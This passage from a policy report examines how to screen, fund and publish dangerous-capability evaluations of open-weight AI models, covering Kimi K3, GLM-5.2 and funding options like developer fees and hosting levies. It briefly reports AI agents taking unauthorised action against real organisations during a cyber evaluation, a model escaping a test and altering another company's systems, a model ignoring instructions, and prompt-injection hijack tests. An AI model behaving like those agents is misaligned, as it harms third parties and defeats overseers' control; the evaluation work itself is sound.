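The 95 per cent prediction interval for predicting quiz scores from agent-test scores is about 16 points either way. An evaluator who wants to save money needs to predict agent-test scores from quiz scores, and the published figures imply an interval of about 23 points either way for that. A model with a predicted agent-test score of 60 per cent could plausibly score from 37 to 83.

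Quizzes also stop distinguishing between models once most of them score well. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on the science quiz GPQA Diamond and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, a difference within the margin of error. But on the exploit-building tasks of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, a gap that doesn't show in the quiz scores.

That comparison is between different subjects, and a biology quiz should predict practical biology skill better than it predicts hacking skill. But results can differ between tests even within biology. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat experts on most tests but not on troubleshooting.

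A high quiz score is a reasonable basis for further testing, but a low score offers limited reassurance because a model with a browser can look up what it doesn't know. If evaluators have to use a quiz as a screen, they should let the model use reference material and include questions about what to do when a procedure goes wrong.

### Closed models as an early warning

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models reach the cyber capability of closed ones 4 to 7 months later. If this lag holds, evaluators can also use a full test of a closed model to forecast what open models will be able to do. The forecast costs little extra because evaluators already test the leading closed models, and it gives a warning before the open model's weights exist.

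But the lag depends on the test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI measured a lag of eight months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public, so its estimate deserves more trust. The lag also varies by subject, and for GLM-5.2 it was shorter in cyber capability than overall.

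The lag between closed and open-weight models affects how long institutions have to prepare. If a closed model crosses a danger threshold on 1 April, an equally capable open-weight model would become public on 1 August with a four-month lag, or on 1 December with an eight-month lag. A hospital network that needs six months to prepare would be two months late in the first case even if it started on 1 April, but in the second it could start as late as 1 June.

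The average lag between closed and open models can also be wrong for a particular capability, especially after closed models improve suddenly. A developer may leave hazardous material out of an open model's training data, or concentrate on a skill that closed developers have neglected. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to have capabilities beyond those measured in the closed model's test.

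The forecast is most useful for deciding when to reserve money and specialists. Evaluators can't tell from it which open-weight release will cross the threshold, so they still have to test the likely candidates.

### Sharing results so that nobody pays twice

Evaluators often repeat each other's tests because the published results lack the detail needed for reuse. A single percentage in a model card doesn't show which tasks the model solved or what scaffold it used. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever aims to fix this with a common format for results, software that converts logs from widely used evaluation tools, and a public collection that anyone can contribute to.

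The coalition argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too strong for agent tests, because using a result twice halves the cost per use and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about as much. But sharing results loses no information, unlike shortening a test. Sharing also makes the shortening methods possible, since item response theory and the middle-difficulty filter both need results for individual tasks from many models.

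Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish a simple file with one row for each attempt by an agent at a task, giving the agent, model, scaffold, task, result and date. For open-weight models, it would help to add the checksum of the weights, the precision, the tokens used and the reason each failed attempt ended. Another evaluator could then confirm that it is testing exactly the same model, which is harder with a closed service that the developer can change.

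Suppose three institutes each plan to spend $8,050 on the same test of GLM-5.2. If one of them runs it and shares its full results, the other two can put their combined $16,100 towards harder tasks or a modified version. They might still repeat about a tenth of the runs, costing about $800 per institute, to check that the first institute set up the model correctly.

Publishing dangerous-capability results needs more care, because full transcripts could contain working exploits and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. An institute could publish successes and failures under coded task names and give the transcripts only to other trusted evaluators. These results would be enough for most statistical uses, though outsiders would have to trust that the tasks were good.

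### AI agents that build the tests

AI agents can now write and revise tests themselves. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) studied how well they do it. Nine agents each had three hours, $100 for their own work and $100 for trial runs to build a short test that would reproduce the results of established benchmarks in coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then ran the finished tests on 13 models and compared the scores with those from 14 benchmarks, some of which the agents had not seen.

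The best agent-built test put about 75 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the established benchmarks. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the benchmarks' own rankings differ enough to limit any test to about 91 per cent. A random sample of 120 public tasks, with quotas set by people, got 68 per cent. Of the eight agent-built tests that assessed every model, only four did better than this sample.

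The agents were much worse at reproducing actual scores. The best result was 23 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and zero is what a test would get if it gave every model the same score. Shortened tests have the same weakness, and because of it, such a test can't be used by itself to judge whether a model is above a danger threshold.

Some of the tests also had faults that a funder might not notice. One used up its budget before it had assessed every model. In another, six of the 20 office-work questions had almost all the weight. Each agent built only one test, so the differences between agents could be partly due to luck.

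Agents may be more useful as assistants to human evaluators. In the study, they repaired faulty questions and grading rules after seeing trial results, work that specialists otherwise do by hand. The example budget allots $150,000 to running the first evaluation and analysing its results. If agents could safely halve that, they would save $75,000, about nine times the token bill for the released version. Zhang and colleagues did not measure such savings, and people would still have to check the agents' work.

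### A staged procedure

Ndzomga's procedure for leaderboards starts with full tests, moves to a smaller set of tasks, and returns to full tests when something important changes. An evaluator can adapt it to tests of dangerous capabilities as follows.

1. Fix the danger threshold first. Choose reference models that already have full results, with at least one above the threshold and one below it.
2. Build a screen of about 20 tasks and run it on the reference models. Include several hard tasks that only the more dangerous one can solve. If the screen can't tell the two apart, replace the tasks.
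3. Screen each new model with tools, several attempts and the full token cap. Twenty tasks with five attempts of 50 million tokens each would cost up to $2,300 at GLM-5.2's price. Two weeks of one person's time brings the total to about $10,000.
4. Order a full test if the model comes close to the dangerous reference model, solves any task that the safer one never solved, or is still improving at the token cap. Do the same if refusals prevent a clear result, because a modified copy might not refuse.
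5. Give a full test to a few randomly chosen models that passed the screen. Use the results to improve it, and publish them task by task where this is safe.
6. Screen older models again when one of the contract's triggers for new tests occurs, such as much better agent software.

The decision to order a full test should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. A false alarm wastes a $110,000 full test. If missing a dangerous model causes $10 million of harm that a warning would have prevented, one miss costs as much as about 91 false alarms. The evaluator should then order a full test whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1.1 per cent ($110,000 ÷ $10 million).

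Suppose 10 out of 200 models are dangerous. A cautious rule sends 9 of the dangerous models and 57 of the harmless ones to a full test, while a strict rule sends 7 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. The table assumes that a full test always gives the right answer.

| Approach | Cost of testing | Dangerous models missed | Cost of missed dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | $22.0 million | 0 | $0 | $22.0 million |
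| Screen with the cautious rule | $9.3 million | 1 | $10 million | $19.3 million |
| Screen with the strict rule | $4.9 million | 3 | $30 million | $34.9 million |

The strict rule has the smallest testing bill but the highest total cost. It clears 174 models, and 3 of them (1.7 per cent) are dangerous, above the 1.1 per cent limit. The cautious rule clears 134 models, and 1 of them (0.7 per cent) is dangerous.

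It is hard to know how many dangerous models a screen would miss, because there are so few to try it on. Even if full tests found no danger in 13 randomly chosen models that had passed the screen, as many as 21 per cent of all the models that pass could still be dangerous. Closed models with full test results can provide more cases, though open-weight models may fail in different ways.

The cautious screen is cheaper than giving every model the full test only if a missed danger costs less than about $12.7 million, and a serious biological attack could cost far more. For biology, a funder should therefore pay for a full test of every model near the frontier, and use the screen only for models so far behind it that a dangerous result would be surprising.

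## Which dangerous-capability checks are skipped, and why

Even well-funded evaluators skip some tests of important open-weight models. The best-documented case is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI wrote in their joint assessment of 23 July 2026, a few days before the planned release of the weights, that they had run only selected cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

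They did not say what those specifics were. Before the weights were released, the institutes could presumably reach the model only through someone else's servers, and an evaluator may not want to send private test questions there. CAISI had avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers.

### What the Kimi K3 results can support

The institutes reported two main tests, ExploitBench and UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for steps towards a full attack. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The table includes some figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

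| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 runs | not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 runs for the best two |

One complete attack in ten runs proves that Kimi K3 can do it, but isn't enough to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 0.3 to 45 per cent. An attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 2 per cent of the time at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one. The comparison with the closed models is also less certain than it looks. If Kimi K3 were as good as a model that succeeded six times in ten, chance would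 still produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time.

The average step reached is better evidence that Kimi K3 trails, because it uses all ten runs. But later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so step 17 of 32 isn't halfway through the attack.

Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent, if the 41 flaws are typical of V8. It is even weaker evidence about flaws in other software. The ExploitBench scores are comparable only within one assessment. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent in its earlier report, and subtracting that from Kimi K3's score would give a lead of about 11 points instead of 8.

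Another 90 attempts on the range would cost only about $4,100 at GLM-5.2's price. If ten of the 100 total attempts succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 5 and 18 per cent.

### The follow-up that did not appear

UK AISI wrote in its July study that it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot released them. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but Kimi K3's overall cyber score still came from ExploitBench alone. As of 25 November, UK AISI's list of published work contained no further test of the model, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published one either. Both may have run tests privately.

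Kimi K3's successor got more attention. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described tests on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on these ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Kimi K3's July results were badly out of date by November, when Moonshot published the new weights.

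UK AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, through a hosted service. The model refused none of the tasks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed little, but retraining it might change more. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of building exploits for recently disclosed flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent.

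Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, but outsiders can't check it because the test is internal. They could, however, check whether retraining the public weights on security material recovers the missing 9.5 points. Other developers could also learn from a good result whether removing such material is worth the effort.

### Coverage by domain

The table covers leading open-weight models released in 2026. As in the earlier table of releases, "unconfirmed" does not mean nobody has done the test.

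| Domain | Published tests | Depth | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | UK AISI, CAISI, Irregular, Anthropic and Japan's institute; some developers' own scores | Practical tasks, including attacks on whole simulated networks | Copies with further training in hacking |
| Biology | CAISI on GLM-5.2; UK AISI on protein models | For GLM-5.2, willingness to answer and level of detail | Accuracy of answers, modified copies, laboratory trials |
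| Chemistry | Unconfirmed | General science questions only | A test of dangerous chemical knowledge or planning |
| AI research ability | Unconfirmed, apart from general software tests | Indirect | Long research tasks that involve training models |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo and Irregular on GLM-5.3 | Findings on one model | The same tests on other models and on modified copies |
| Persuasion and fraud | Unconfirmed | Methods exist | Trials with people, tests of complete fraud schemes |

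Cyber tests are frequent enough to show change from one release to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 could handle difficult individual tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to progress further. The model's successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

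Z.ai also worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects. This tested the model and was also useful to defenders, which helps explain why the companies took part.

Cyber scores don't reliably predict results in other domains, because a model can be near the frontier in one domain and well behind in another. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. The Decoder suggests this is because Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. US officials have accused Moonshot of such copying.

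### Why biology gets so little practical testing

CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct. Accuracy matters because a confident wrong answer might slow an attacker down. Checking it requires experts and carefully guarded questions, and even correct answers don't show that a novice could carry out the work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with help from either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, so the trial found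 no significant benefit from AI.

These percentages represent only four or five people in each group. The true effect could plausibly range from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, and 7 points would roughly double the internet group's success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

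A conclusive trial would need far more than 153 novices. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, evaluators need about 320 people in each group, or 640 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At $40 an hour for 100 hours each, 153 novices would cost about $610,000 in pay alone, and 640 would cost about $2.6 million. Easier tasks would reduce the number of people needed, because more participants would succeed, but the results would be weaker evidence about a real attack.

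Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. CAISI later rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the null result for mid-2025 models can't rule out danger from the open-weight models of 2026. Nobody can run a trial like this for every release. It makes more sense to run an occasional laboratory trial on the strongest available model, then use cheaper tests to see which open-weight models come close to it.

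Some protein models also have open weights. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and help researchers predict or design new ones. In October 2026, UK AISI assessed whether developers can make such models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This filtering was effective and selective, but further training could undo it. A filtered protein model therefore needs a test after retraining as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

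On the same day, the institute published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, withholding a tool's weights offers less protection, and tests of a general open-weight model should cover its ability to build tools as well as its knowledge.

### AI research, deception and persuasion

Tests of AI research ability measure whether an agent could speed up the development of more capable AI. General coding scores are only a rough substitute, because research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting failures. In its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi says the model spent 167 "missions" building a simulator in which a virtual human learned to walk for 11.2 seconds. When one approach to the arm movements failed, the model ran separate experiments on the simulator instead of adjusting the same setting further.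 Kimi chose this single example, but it suggests the model is strong enough to justify a proper test.

Open-weight models mostly lack results on deception and sabotage, and GLM-5.3 is the main exception. Apollo studied the model's reasoning about training, and Irregular found that it repeatedly ignored instructions. UK AISI has published work on whether recent frontier models would sabotage safety research, and on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. In its list of publications, UK AISI names no open-weight model in a comparable test, though it may have included some without naming them there.

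These tests matter for open weights because a company that runs an agent on its own servers has to notice unwanted behaviour itself.

Persuasion tests also need people, but they can be run online. UK AISI's study in *Science* in December 2025 involved almost 77,000 participants and 19 models. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Anyone with the weights can do this training, so a persuasion test should include a retrained copy of the model. The institute has also developed a way to measure how much models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. Applying these methods to the strongest open-weight models should cost much less than developing them did.

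### Whether money explains the gaps

The estimates below use the server rents, token prices and expert wages given earlier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it takes up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 2,800 at 8 bits. An evaluator would need to rent three to five servers to run it.

| Missing check | Approximate cost | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More cyber tests of Kimi K3 | $8,000 in tokens for 70 narrow tasks at GLM-5.2's price, or $51,000 to $85,000 a month for servers | Hosting before release; limited staff, secrecy or interest in the successor afterwards |
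| Kimi K3.1 Pro retrained for hacking | Similar server rent, plus training and staff | Too few specialists; danger of creating and storing the copy |
| Accuracy of biology answers without refusals | $30,000 for 200 hours of expert grading, plus servers | Secrecy and too few specialists |
| A large laboratory trial | At least $2.6 million | Money and time |
| AI research ability | About $9,500 for one run of PaperBench | Other priorities, limited staff |
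| Deception and sabotage | Mostly staff time | Too few specialists |
| Persuasion | $20,000 to pay 2,000 people $10 each | Other priorities, no duty to test |

Cost does not appear to be the main reason evaluators skip tests. Several have paid for complex cyber ranges, while some tests that cost less than building one range lack published results. Only the laboratory trial is expensive enough for price alone to be a convincing explanation.

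A fixed budget still forces choices, because running all of the cheaper checks on every leading model would take a lot of staff time. More money could eventually train and attract specialists, but a grant next month to pay for tokens would do little for an institute with nobody free to build the test or read the transcripts.

Secrecy is an especially hard reason to assess for why a check appears to be missing. UK AISI kept its individual results for open-weight models private in 2025, and a finding about biological weapons would be more sensitive than most. Governments may therefore know more than the public table shows. They could at least state which kinds of test they ran, without revealing the questions or methods.

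Weak legal duties help explain why developers skip checks, more than why institutes do. European law requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models, but they can report to the European Commission without publishing everything. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt from federal review, which removes another source of pressure on developers.

Security can also be an obstacle to testing. UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened its test environments. An evaluator with a model retrained for hacking has to guard against the model escaping and against someone stealing it. It would be reasonable to postpone that test until the environment is secure, but the published results should mention the delay.

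A developer can legitimately save money by skipping checks on a model that is too weak to matter. That judgement was easier to defend when open-weight models were further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results make it hard to defend for cyber capabilities, and attackers don't need a frontier model for every attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In biology, a developer that considers its model too weak should say which model it compared it with and what that model could do.

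### Whether testing after release is worth it

The objection to these checks is that testing changes little once the weights are out. Nobody can withdraw the copies, and attackers may even use a bad result to choose which model to download. The same specialists could instead test an unreleased model, which might still be fixed if they found a problem. Full tests of closed models also give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do, so testing the open-weight models too may only confirm what defenders should have expected.

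This objection is strongest when the result wouldn't change anybody's plans, and much weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders can patch software. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted users of Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had comparable models. Defenders can learn which kinds of repair have become urgent from a test that shows an open-weight model catching up. They can also use the model to help with the repairs. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off an attack by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder.

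Buyers can also act on results. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, but the model resisted automated attacks less well than the American closed models. A bank that read this could still use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but should limit what it can do without approval. Hosting companies can add filters. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some of them to sign a separate agreement, which Moonshot could use to demand such measures.

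In biology, fewer people can respond quickly to a bad result, because vaccines and other countermeasures take much longer than software patches. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more strictly, and governments could pay for better disease surveillance. Before paying for a test, a funder should ask who would act on the result. If nobody would, the money would be better spent on preparation or on tests before the next release.

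### A form for recording an omitted check

An evaluator could fill in this form for each important test it skips and publish it with the results. The example uses a fictional institute.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, checksum and precision | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released weights, 8 bits, checksum attached |
| Omitted check | The domain, task and version of the model | Accuracy of biology answers after removing refusals |
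| Decision | Who decided, and when | Head of biology testing, 14 December 2026 |
| Main reason | Cost, access, hosting, staff, security or expected weakness | No qualified grader available before March |
| Evidence | What supports the reason; whether a private result exists | Two graders assigned to another evaluation; no private result |
| Estimated cost | Money and staff time needed to do the test | $30,000 for grading, one month of server rent, two staff for one month |
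| Limit on conclusions | What readers must not infer | The cyber results do not show that the model is safe in biology |
| Trigger | What would make the test necessary, with a number where possible | The model scores within 5 points of a closed model that exceeds the biology threshold |
| Next step | Who will do the test or review the decision, and by when | Deputy director reviews the decision by 1 March 2027 |

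## Choosing a lasting way to pay

A record of skipped tests is only useful if somebody can later pay to run them, and the list gets longer with every release. A lasting arrangement has to bring in money year after year. Four questions help to compare the options:

1. **Coverage:** does it pay for tests of free models from foreign developers?
2. **Independence:** is the tester free of influence from whoever pays?
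3. **Timing:** is the money available before a release or soon after it?
4. **Growth:** does the income rise when testing gets more expensive?

Coverage rules out more funding arrangements than any other criterion. Since most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, an arrangement that reaches only American or European developers would miss GLM, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek.

### What a year of testing would cost

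The budget below covers full evaluations of 12 leading open-weight releases and screening of another 40. It uses the prices from earlier sections, including $200,000 a year for staff and $150 an hour for experts.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, 12 releases | $110,000 each, including three modified versions | $1.32 million |
| Week-long tasks, 12 releases | 20 tasks × 5 attempts × 1 billion tokens, at GLM-5.2's price | $550,000 |
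| Biology answers, 12 releases | 200 hours of expert grading, two staff for a month, servers for a week | $900,000 |
| AI research ability, 12 releases | Three runs of PaperBench at $9,500 | $340,000 |
| Deception and sabotage, 12 releases | Two staff for a month | $400,000 |
| Persuasion, 12 releases | 2,000 participants at $10, one person for a month | $440,000 |
| Screening, 40 releases | $10,000 each | $400,000 |
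| Full cyber tests after screening | 13 of the 40, at $110,000 | $1.43 million |
| New test material | Two cyber ranges with human comparison groups, one expert attempt at each week-long task | $380,000 |
| Closed comparison models | Two a year, tokens only | $200,000 |
| Laboratory trial in biology | One every two years: $2.6 million in pay, doubled to cover space, materials and supervision | $2.6 million |
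| Management, security and repeated tests | 25 per cent of everything above | $2.24 million |
| **Total** | | **about $11.2 million** |

The total is slightly more than CAISI's whole budget and about a seventh of UK AISI's. Without the laboratory trial, it would be about $8 million. The assumption that a third of screened models need a full cyber test comes from the cautious screening rule described earlier, and a better screen would lower that share.

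The programme needs about 14 full-time specialists outside the laboratory. If they cost $400,000 a year each instead of $200,000, the total rises to about $14.7 million.

Tokens cost only about $1.4 million, but that cost is the most likely to grow. If the cost of running the best models rises 3 to 18 times in a year, as it did on the benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied, next year's programme would cost between $15 million and $41 million. The upper end is probably too high for cyber tests, and an evaluator could run fewer tasks if costs rose. Still, a fixed grant of $11.2 million might not pay for the same tests for long.

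### Public budgets and the crash-test precedent

Governments already test products that anyone can buy. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. It buys the cars from dealers with public money, so a manufacturer can't send it a car strengthened for the test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests and also buys cars from dealers.

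As with crash tests, a government can test a foreign open-weight model without the developer's money or permission, and it doesn't even have to buy the model. The comparison is weaker after the test. Carmakers respond to bad ratings because customers read them, but AI customers have less reason to care about dangerous capabilities. Carmakers can also recall a defective car, but nobody can recall a model's weights. Evaluators also have to consider what users might do to the model afterwards, which is much less of a concern for crash testers.

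If the legislature approves public money before the year begins, an institute can start work on the day a model is released. But the institute has to ask for more each time its costs rise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate frontier models before release, but developers can go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI's funding didn't keep up with its costs, it would miss deadlines, and the requirement would have little effect.

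The same analysis suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories to test, government testers could be faster and more independent than private assessors starting from scratch. That argument is weaker for the 52 releases in the example budget, but most of those need only a screen.

An evaluator that is independent of developers can still depend on politicians, as the reported pause in CAISI's publications showed. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centres as outside assessors, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, which would keep the extra cost manageable.

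The Federation had the government's classified cyber tests in mind, but the same centres could test downloaded weights. They would still depend on the government for their income, so they would be a better check on technical mistakes than on political pressure. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive early access to models. Such criteria could help an open-weight developer decide which defenders should get a model first.

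Public funding may also be the easiest option to agree on. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes requiring Americans to get federal permission to publish weights but supports government funding for independent cybersecurity research.

### Fees paid by developers

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies also paid an annual fee of about $440,000 for each prescription drug covered by the programme. One application fee would pay for full tests of 14 open-weight models at about $330,000 each, as in the example budget.

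Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI. Developers profit from their models and know the most about the risks, but may spend too little on studying or reducing those risks. Compulsory fees would make developers pay without letting them choose the evaluator.

Critics of the drug fees argue that an agency that gets much of its money from an industry starts to treat that industry as its customer. Every few years, the agency negotiates the programme's terms with drug companies, including targets for how quickly it reviews applications. Fast reviews help patients when the drug is good, but deadlines can also pressure reviewers to settle doubts quickly. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by charging fees without promising a decision date, although developers would then reasonably complain about delays.

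The more serious difficulty is that a requirement to pay would not reach every developer. A drug company pays because it can't legally sell a new drug in the United States without approval, but a developer in Beijing can publish weights on a website without selling anything. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States requires of its own developers. A regulator could make payment a condition of selling services in its market, which might work for a company with many customers there but would not work for one that only gives its model away.

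Fees provide money in time for testing if developers have to pay before release, and a regulator can raise the fees as tests get more expensive. But if only domestic developers pay, either their fees also cover tests of foreign competitors' models or those models go untested.

Letting developers hire their own evaluators would be worse. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused a security the top rating, the bank could go to another. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Unless someone other than the developers assigns the auditors, this will have the same weakness.

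### Would fees drive out small developers?

A flat fee of $330,000 would hardly matter to a company like Amazon, but it would end most academic releases. A university group with a $10,000 grant would need 33 such grants to pay it. Fees could therefore leave open-weight development to the largest companies and reduce the research that depends on access to weights.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep those companies from designing the fee, though it doesn't make their warnings wrong.

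The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The drug-fee law allows the fee to be waived for a small company's first application. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, varied its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The think tank Third Way would instead cover any laboratory that releases a frontier model in the United States, and would define "frontier" by training volume and capability.

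A revenue threshold could exempt a developer like DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and doesn't need large sales to build a strong model. A capability threshold could impose the full fee on a small group that makes a surprisingly good model, and it requires somebody to measure capability first.

It therefore seems better to use capability to decide which models get tested and revenue to decide who pays. A common fund would screen every plausible model for $10,000 each and pay for full tests of the dangerous ones. Developers with more than, say, $50 million in yearly revenue would contribute to the fund. For Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, a $330,000 contribution would be about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. A university group would pay nothing, even if its model needed a full test.

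The choice of models to test shouldn't depend on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. An article in Tech Policy Press cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and the article argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously. Fees shouldn't depend on publication either, because if only closed developers had to pay, a company could avoid the cost of testing by publishing its weights.

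Publicly funded tests don't fully answer the objection, because a small developer may also lose time. If a law required a test before release, a university group could wait weeks for an evaluator. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) earlier advised the US government to set criteria for which open-weight models need testing before release. Clear criteria would let most small developers publish without waiting.

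### A levy on hosting companies

A government that can't charge a foreign developer can still charge the domestic companies that earn money from its model. Cloud and hosting companies would pay a small share of their revenue from open-weight models into a testing fund:

levy rate = yearly cost of the programme ÷ yearly revenue from hosting open-weight models

The revenue is the uncertain part because large cloud companies don't generally report it separately. The table therefore uses three assumed totals for the companies subject to the levy.

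| Assumed hosting revenue | Rate for the full programme ($11.2 million) | Rate without the laboratory trial ($8 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| $2 billion | 0.56% | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.22% | 0.16% |

At the middle figure, a customer who spends $100,000 a year on hosted open models would pay at most $560 more. Hosts would probably pass most of the levy on. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) observes that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves them little profit to absorb the levy. But an increase of half a per cent is much smaller than the differences in price between hosts.

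The levy does very well on coverage because it applies regardless of where a model comes from. It also does well on independence, provided hosts have no say in who runs the tests. The fund collects money throughout the year, so it can hold a reserve for the next release. Spreading the cost over all hosts partly solves the free-rider problem, since a host can no longer rely on its competitors to pay for testing.

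Customers can avoid the levy, however, by using a host abroad or running the model on their own machines. Attackers can do the same, though the levy is meant to pay for tests, not to discourage use. Accountants would also argue about what counts as revenue from an open model when a company sells a product built on a modified one. A simple rule, such as charging only companies that sell access by the token, would miss some revenue but cost less to enforce.

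The levy's income may not grow enough to cover the cost of testing, because income rises with spending on hosted models, while the cost depends on how difficult the models are to test. If token prices fall fivefold and customers use only three times as many tokens, hosting revenue falls by 40 per cent, and the government would need to raise the rate. At the top of next year's estimated range, a $41 million programme would require a levy of about 2 per cent on $2 billion in revenue, which hosts would probably resist.

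### Pooled funds and who should run them

Companies could also pool their money voluntarily. The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. It supports AI safety research in general. Even if all of the initial $10 million went to evaluating open-weight models, it would pay for less than 11 months of the example programme.

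A voluntary fund can pay for tests of foreign models if its members agree. But most of its founding companies make their money mainly from closed models, which gives them a reason to publicise the dangers of open ones. An independent administrator would therefore matter as much as it does when developers pay for tests of their own models.

American competition law may be another obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing together or pooling resources, even when this would clearly help. A fund that only collects money and hires evaluators should raise fewer concerns than one in which competitors discuss their release plans, but lawyers would still want clear rules.

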